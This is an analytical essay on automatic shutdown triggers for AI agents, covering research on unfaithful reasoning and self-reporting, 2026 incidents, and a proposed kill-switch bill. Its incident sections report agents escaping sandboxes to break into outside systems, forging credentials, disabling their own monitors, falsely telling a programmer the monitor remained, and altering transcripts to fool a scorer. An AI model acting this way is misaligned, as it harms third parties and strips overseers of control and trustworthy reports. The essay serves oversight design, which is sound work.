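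The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that experiment, hints which had influenced a model's answer appeared in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints appeared in the reasoning between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending more on the model's family and training than on its size. Hints that appealed to consistency appeared least often, at 35.5 per cent.

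In a simple keyword search, Young found that the hint was acknowledged in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to users. An overseer who sees only the answers will therefore miss most of these influences. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

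Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify each one differently. This suggests a check on two answers that should have a fixed relation, as the two currents in a residual-current device should be equal. If a model says yes to "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?", it should say no to "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?" A monitor could check that without knowing the length of either river, though a model that is consistently wrong would pass.

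These experiments may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a complicated theft might take many steps of reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. But it also cites work showing that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. According to Young, other researchers have shown that models can hide information in innocent-looking reasoning.

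A monitor in everyday use also lacks the researchers' main advantage, knowing what the hint was. It could partly make up for this by rerunning an agent with one part of its input removed. If an agent approves a loan, refuses it when one email is deleted, and never mentions the email in its reasoning, a person should review the email. Both runs would need the same random seed to keep chance differences from causing false trips. Each part tested would need its own run, so this method would suit occasional large decisions better than thousands of small ones.

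### Asking a model to report itself

An agent's report can also be compared with a record of its session. Even an honest report leaves things out. An agent that runs 400 commands and sums them up in ten lines may not mention 390 of them. A person or another model therefore has to decide which omissions matter.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour while they worked. The tool opened a channel to an AI or human monitor, where the models could state what they had done and how serious it was. The 150 test cases tempted them to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer, or let a user's age or another personal attribute bias their advice. Another model, GPT-5, then read each full session and judged whether there had been anything to report.

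When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that GPT-5 had flagged. The figure rose to 87 per cent when the instructions required at least one call to the tools, and to 147 per cent, meaning more reports than cases, when the instructions tied the model's final evaluation to making a call. The extra reports were nearly all about minor or non-existent misbehaviour. No report described the misbehaviour as highly serious, even where GPT-5 had rated it highly serious. In one such case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash filed a report but called the problem "a low-severity bias".

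Most models called the AI monitor more often than the human one. When Golchin and Wetter offered junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the lead received almost no reports. They conclude that the models preferred whichever monitor seemed most lenient. A more innocent possibility is that the models had labelled their misbehaviour as minor, and a junior reviewer is a natural choice for minor problems.

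Golchin and Wetter also interpret the low reporting rate as unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. But a model may be able to use a reporting tool without recognising that it has done anything wrong. The experiment can't fully separate unwillingness from this failure to recognise misbehaviour, and its standard of comparison was a model's opinion. Either way, a shutdown trigger that relies on a confession of serious misbehaviour will never trip if the models never report a case as serious.

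The models could also switch the monitoring off. In one version of the experiment, the first calls to a model's chosen tool failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then disabled monitoring in 47 per cent of its runs when it had two monitors to choose from. This is another reason to keep the log in separate software.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers are learning to translate some of the internal calculations that produce a model's words into text, which can also be compared with the model's written reasoning. If a model wrote that it was tidying up old files while its internal activity indicated that it was trying to hide evidence, the mismatch would be a reason to stop it.

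In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that explaining a model's workings completely has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text looks more achievable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Unlike the model's own explanation, such a readout doesn't depend on what the model writes, but the translation can be wrong too. A mismatch might mean that the reasoning was misleading or that the translator made a mistake, and engineers can't tell which with only two channels. They could estimate how often the translator errs by testing it on models with a motive they had planted. The readout might also miss a harm that the model didn't represent as harmful, such as deleting a database it had misidentified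 as a spare copy.

### Training the mismatch away

Electric current does not adapt to the device that measures it, but AI developers continually adjust their models to score better. If they penalise a model whenever its words and actions disagree, it can avoid the penalty either by behaving well and reporting honestly or by giving a false account that the monitor accepts.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor flags the 80 in which the model's written reasoning reveals the cheating. The developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, and the number of flags falls to five. The monitor would record the same five flags whether the model now cheats on only six tasks and reveals five of them, or still cheats on 100 and reveals five.

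Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed both effects in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model when a monitor found signs in its reasoning that it was exploiting flaws in its tests. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more training it kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

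Training can also reduce disclosure when nobody penalises disclosure. Young reports that Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers they could reach by exploiting hints. The models began to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

However, Golchin and Wetter cite a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to call a reporting tool when they schemed against their users. The training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. Other teams have trained models to admit hidden objectives or to confess broken rules after finishing a task. Training for honesty can evidently work, at least where the researchers know what the model did and can reward a true report. The danger is greater when the reward depends only on whether two channels match.

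Developers could keep the shutdown trigger's comparison out of training and use a different one to improve the model. Training would then no longer directly reward the model for evading the trigger, but choosing between versions could still favor evasion. If a company tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one that trips the trigger least, that version may be the best behaved or the one that conceals the most. To find out which, the company's engineers would need some tests in which cheating leaves a trace that the model cannot alter, such as a changed file on a separate machine. They would have to keep the results of those tests out of both training and the choice of version.

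## AI incidents of 2026 and the shutdown rules proposed after them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers or weakened the software that was monitoring them. Most of the break-ins began as internal tests. None of the investigators tested a residual trigger on the records, so whether one would have tripped can only be inferred. The delays before the companies found out are better documented.

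| Case | What the agents did, and when | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Reached the internet, 8 July | 19–20 July | 11–12 days |
| Claude models, three intrusions | Earliest in April | 24 July | About three months |
| Claude model, fourth intrusion | January | August | About seven months |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | Broke in, 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
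| OpenAI agents and their monitors | Weakened monitoring, 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | Up to 17 days |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection, and could get software packages only through a package store inside OpenAI's network. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the store to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer.

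OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

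Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until the two companies compared information on 20 July, a day after a new alert. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files because an attacker had taken them.

A trigger modelled on a residual-current device would naturally compare the outside traffic that the evaluation permitted with the traffic that actually left the network. Some outside traffic was permitted because the store sometimes had to fetch packages from elsewhere, so a monitor would have had to match each outgoing request with a package that an agent was allowed to install. The first page the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which no package request could explain. This comparison would therefore very probably have triggered a shutdown three days before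 the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

The monitor would have been less reliable against some of what came later. On 13 July the agents got the store to fetch a harmful file that looked like an ordinary package, and a monitor that checked only whether each download was a package might have let it through. Other experiments were allowed to browse the web through a separate service. A single total for the whole research network would have mixed their traffic with that of the sealed sandboxes, so the monitor would have needed a separate balance for each run.

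The message board offers a second pair of counts to compare, new folders and package requests. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should leave nothing in the store except what package downloads account for. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and the agents wrote many of the messages as folder names. Comparing the two counts would probably have shown a large residual within hours.

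Neither comparison would have helped much if it had only raised another alert. Staff had already seen the agents' message board in June and let the run continue. The staff at Marshall and THORP had similarly explained away their own mismatches.

### Four tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

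Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and identified the three incidents the next day. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

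Of the four cases, this one is closest to the residual-current device. No outside traffic was permitted, whatever the model was doing, yet some was observed. A meter on the cable could have been set to trip barely above zero, and it would almost certainly have tripped in the first minutes of a run that lasted 10 hours or more.

Its success would still have depended on who set the permitted amount. If Irregular believed the connection was supposed to be open and had configured the meter, it would have entered "open" in both places, and the two records would have agreed. Anthropic should therefore have supplied the permitted figure and Irregular the measured one. A simpler precaution, similar to pressing an RCD's test button, would have been to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run and confirm that the attempt failed.

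Such traffic is much harder to find in text than with a network meter, because a transcript can mention a web address even when nothing has left the network. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes searching for further cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents again, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. As a shutdown trigger, the first stage would have stopped more than a million runs for each run involved in an incident.

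Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious-package incident, because the model, Claude Mythos 5, argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. The company's new live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably, so reading a model's output can work, but a count of bytes on a cable has the advantage that a model's arguments cannot change it.

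### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

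The comparison that suits the Claude tests would probably have failed here. An agent looking up health spending has a good reason to visit a government statistics site, and the break-in used the same connection as the legitimate research. If OpenAI had logged every request and measured the traffic on the cable, the two records would have matched, and the monitor would have missed the break-in as a residual-current device misses a balanced fault.

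A usable comparison was possible at Services Australia's end. OpenAI told the agency that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. If the agency had kept a list of the files its staff had installed and regularly compared it with the files on the machine, the comparison would have revealed the extra one, provided it was still there at the next check. But the agency would have controlled that trigger, which could only have taken the portal offline. The agent could still have tried another site, as it had done about an hour earlier.

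OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The harm was therefore probably small, but the case matters for trigger design because many useful agents need open internet access.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

The October cases arose during ordinary programming work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the company's chat app, which suggests that it treated the alerts as messages. Three days later, a second agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not.

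ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers the same disclosure. OpenAI has not established whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight, and Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the cause as unknown. A residual trigger would not need to know. It could compare two counts:

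r = agents running − agents reporting to the monitor

The first count would come from the system that allocates computers to agents, and the second from the monitor. If 500 agents are running and only 499 report to the monitor, something is wrong with one of them. Agents that are just starting or finishing would normally cause a small difference between the counts, so the trigger would have to wait perhaps a minute before acting. With that delay, it would probably have caught the second agent. It might also have caught the several other cases, reported by The Korea Times, in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

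It would have missed the first agent if the monitor was still running and only its alerts had stopped. A working alert system is also silent when nothing is wrong, so engineers would have to send a harmless test alert every few minutes and check that it arrives.

The false denial provides another pair of records to compare, since the agent's statement about whether the monitor was still there contradicted the history of changes to the code. But nobody should have needed to ask the agent. A program could have compared the copied code with a list of components that every project must contain, and refused to run it if any were missing.

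### Keeping the trigger out of reach

An appliance cannot rewire the RCD that protects its circuit, but an agent that writes code and administers computers may be able to tamper with its own shutdown trigger. The 2026 cases show that an agent can try this without any hostility toward its overseers. The agents in the Hugging Face case studied how to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating.

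Some attempts succeeded on a small scale. METR found that in some places agents could make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some such deception, which would be around 90 of the approximately 1,300 in its collection. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen that report when it published its own, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Either way, a transcript that the agent helps to produce is a poor choice for one of the two channels.

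The package store would have been a convenient place to count outgoing requests, but the agents had administrator control of it for more than a week and could have edited the count. A meter on separate network equipment, with its passwords kept out of the research environment, would have been much harder for them to reach. OpenAI's plans move in this direction, with two independent layers of network isolation and controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

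The list of permitted traffic, the threshold and the switch need the same protection. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. A trigger that could only cancel the old passwords would have tripped without stopping them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act as a list of triggers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917. It was still in committee in mid-September, and a policy paper of 12 November described it as a proposal. That paper also listed an executive order of 18 September by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

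The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the text published by Lieu's office, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill separately defines the triggers as "covered incidents", after which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act.

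| Covered incident | What a monitor could compare or count | What somebody would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | Instructions sent against processes still running | Whether interference or an ordinary fault caused the delay |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Harm against a fixed limit | Whether the system caused it, and whether anyone intended the conduct |
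| Concealment of an action | The monitor's record against an independent log | Whether the gap is concealment or a fault |
| Concealment of a capability or intention | No reliable pair | What the system can do or intends |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal | No reliable pair | What the goal was |

Interference with shutdown is the most promising of these for an automatic trigger. If a company orders a system to stop at noon and its processors are still working at one minute past, the record of the order and the record of processor activity disagree. The company could then cut the power without knowing whether the model had resisted or a technician had typed the wrong name. The limit on deaths and damage also relies mostly on measurement, but it would trigger a shutdown only after the harm had occurred.

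Intention is much harder to establish. In July Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It had by then rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Even then, the internal activity provided only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. An official who had to decide within hours whether a system had concealed an intention would have far less evidence.

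The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario do include some events that engineers could measure, such as a system changing its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights. A program can compare current restrictions with approved ones, or a record of who opened the weights with a list of people allowed to. But the bill lists these events as examples of a system that "pursues" an unintended goal. Under a strict reading, an agent that removed its monitor while doing its assigned coding job might not qualify, and OpenAI cannot say what goal the agents in October were pursuing. The drafters could avoid the problem by making each of these events a covered incident in its own right.

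### Incidents that happen during tests

Every trigger in the bill applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because testers try to provoke concealment and sabotage, and companies would have a reason to test less if each success counted as a covered incident.

Yet the Hugging Face break-in and all four Claude intrusions happened during evaluations, and OpenAI describes the access to Australian government sites as part of internal training and evaluation. The incident that the sponsors held up as an example may therefore fall outside their own definition. A lawyer could argue that it falls within the definition, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment from which agents can reach third-party servers is not controlled.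 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could rely on that to try to avoid an order.

Measuring at the boundary of the test environment would settle most of these arguments. The exclusion could cover everything that happens inside the environment and end as soon as unauthorised traffic leaves it. Testers could then provoke any behaviour they liked, and the open connection at Irregular would have counted from the first packet.

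The reporting rule also depends on the company noticing an incident, because the 15-day deadline would start only when the company becomes aware of it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to become aware, then waited at least 29 more before it emailed the agency. A 15-day limit would have helped with the second delay if it had applied, though the bill requires a report only to the American government.

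### How much to switch off

Under the bill, the Secretary must make a determination, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, before an order is issued. That is a careful way to decide whether to shut down a service with millions of users, but it would be too slow for a fast-moving agent. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator control of several of its clusters in under 13 hours.

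Rules inside a company can work faster. Under OpenAI's new procedure, its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles Enbridge's ten-minute rule, and staff could stretch the deadline in the same way. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face has also shortened its response time. The agents first ran commands on its servers on a Saturday, and the company promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal will reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

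*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options for shutting down an AI system into levels, from the hardware up to the software and networks through which the system acts. Each level has an owner with the technical power to intervene, who may not be the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Before giving an order, somebody has to find out where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive action that will end it, who controls that action and how to verify that it worked.

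A household RCD avoids these questions of diagnosis because its maker has already connected one sensor to one switch. A company could do the same for narrow comparisons. If a sandbox should have no outside traffic, a meter on its connection can freeze that sandbox and nothing else, so the company decides how much to shut down before anything goes wrong.

Stopping agents at their developer would not be enough once an incident has spread. By 12 July the agents had left small programs running on Hugging Face's servers, and these programs collected instructions from a public web page. Stopping every agent at OpenAI would have cut off the instructions but left the programs in place, and only Hugging Face could remove them. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that an agent which escapes without its developer's knowledge will require broader action and more coordination.

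The bill would have the Secretary consider a range of measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities, through suspension, to full shutdown or a switch to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. This range of measures serves the same purpose as selective tripping in a building. However, the milder measures are risky for some faults. At half speed, the agents at Hugging Face would still have done what they did, but in about a day instead of 13 hours. Removing their network access would have been a better first step.

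Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him as saying that a local shutdown is "technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable, but that companies have an incentive to avoid it because it costs money and gives rivals an advantage. This is a serious obstacle to shutting down a public service, but a much smaller one to stopping a test. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first suspected a problem, and a false trip in one sandbox would waste a few hours of computing. Most of these incidents also began in tests, so tests are the obvious place to try an automatic trip first.

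### A signal that keeps the system running

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a stricter form of the regular confirmations that the RAND researchers discussed for treaties. A data-centre chip would stop completely, rather than just slow down, unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker who cut the cable or jammed the line would then stop the system instead of freeing it, much as some portable RCDs trip when their supply fails.

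The drawback is that lost messages cause false shutdowns. If one message in a million goes missing, a single chip will stop by mistake about once in two years. At a site with 9,100 chips, the number used earlier for 10 MW, the expected number of false stops is

9,100 × 1,440 / 1,000,000 ≈ 13 a day

because there are 1,440 minutes in a day. Since a large job may need thousands of chips at once, each stop could interrupt the whole job. Allowing three missed messages in a row would nearly eliminate stops from isolated losses, at the price of a three-minute delay. It would not help when a network failure blocked every message for an hour and the whole site went dark.

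A keep-alive signal still needs a rule for when to withhold it. A residual monitor could supply that rule by sending the signal only while its two records agree. The system would then stop if the records diverged, the monitor broke down or someone switched the monitor off, which covers the October cases. This design would fail if an agent could produce the signal itself. The agents in July forged credentials more than once, so the signing key would have to be kept where agents could not reach it.

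### Who may restart

A householder who resets an RCD too soon does little harm, because the device trips again within milliseconds if the fault remains. OpenAI's restart on 7 July had no such protection. Engineers had closed the route they knew about, but nothing would reliably trip when the agents found another, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

This suggests that an engineer on duty might be allowed to restart a sandbox if the same trigger is still armed and the original fault would trip it again. If nobody knows whether it would, the decision should go to people who have found out what caused the trip and whose deadlines don't depend on the decision.

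OpenAI has since said that its new incident plan must assign responsibility for certain decisions, including whether to approve restoration. The company now clears each type of work separately, and it did not automatically re-enable even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests. The U.S. Congress bill does not specify what a company must show before it may switch a system back on, or who would check. It does let a company contest an order. The company could petition within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to court within 60 days.

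The bill is stronger on making sure that a shutdown has happened. A company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government must verify this by audit, inspection or other means. What happened at OpenAI supports this precaution. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

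### An AI that wants to be switched off

All these proposals put the trigger outside the system. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead proposed an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers would grant shutdown as the reward for useful work. If it became able to escape their control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would also warn them of what it could do. But it might also learn to behave badly so that frightened people would shut it down sooner.

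An external trip works regardless of the system's goals, as long as the system cannot reach it. Self-shutdown depends on those goals and on the system's understanding of its situation, which was wrong in some of the Claude tests. Mythos 5's reasoning included both the possibility that it was on the real internet and the judgment that publishing its package would then be wrong, but it returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated.

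An agent can detect things that a meter would not. During an attack, one of Anthropic's research models detected that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, and it stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the company thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A command that lets an agent report a task as impossible and end its run would take almost no effort to add. It would not replace a meter on the cable, since an agent can decline to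 use it, but it might reduce the number of incidents the meter has to catch.
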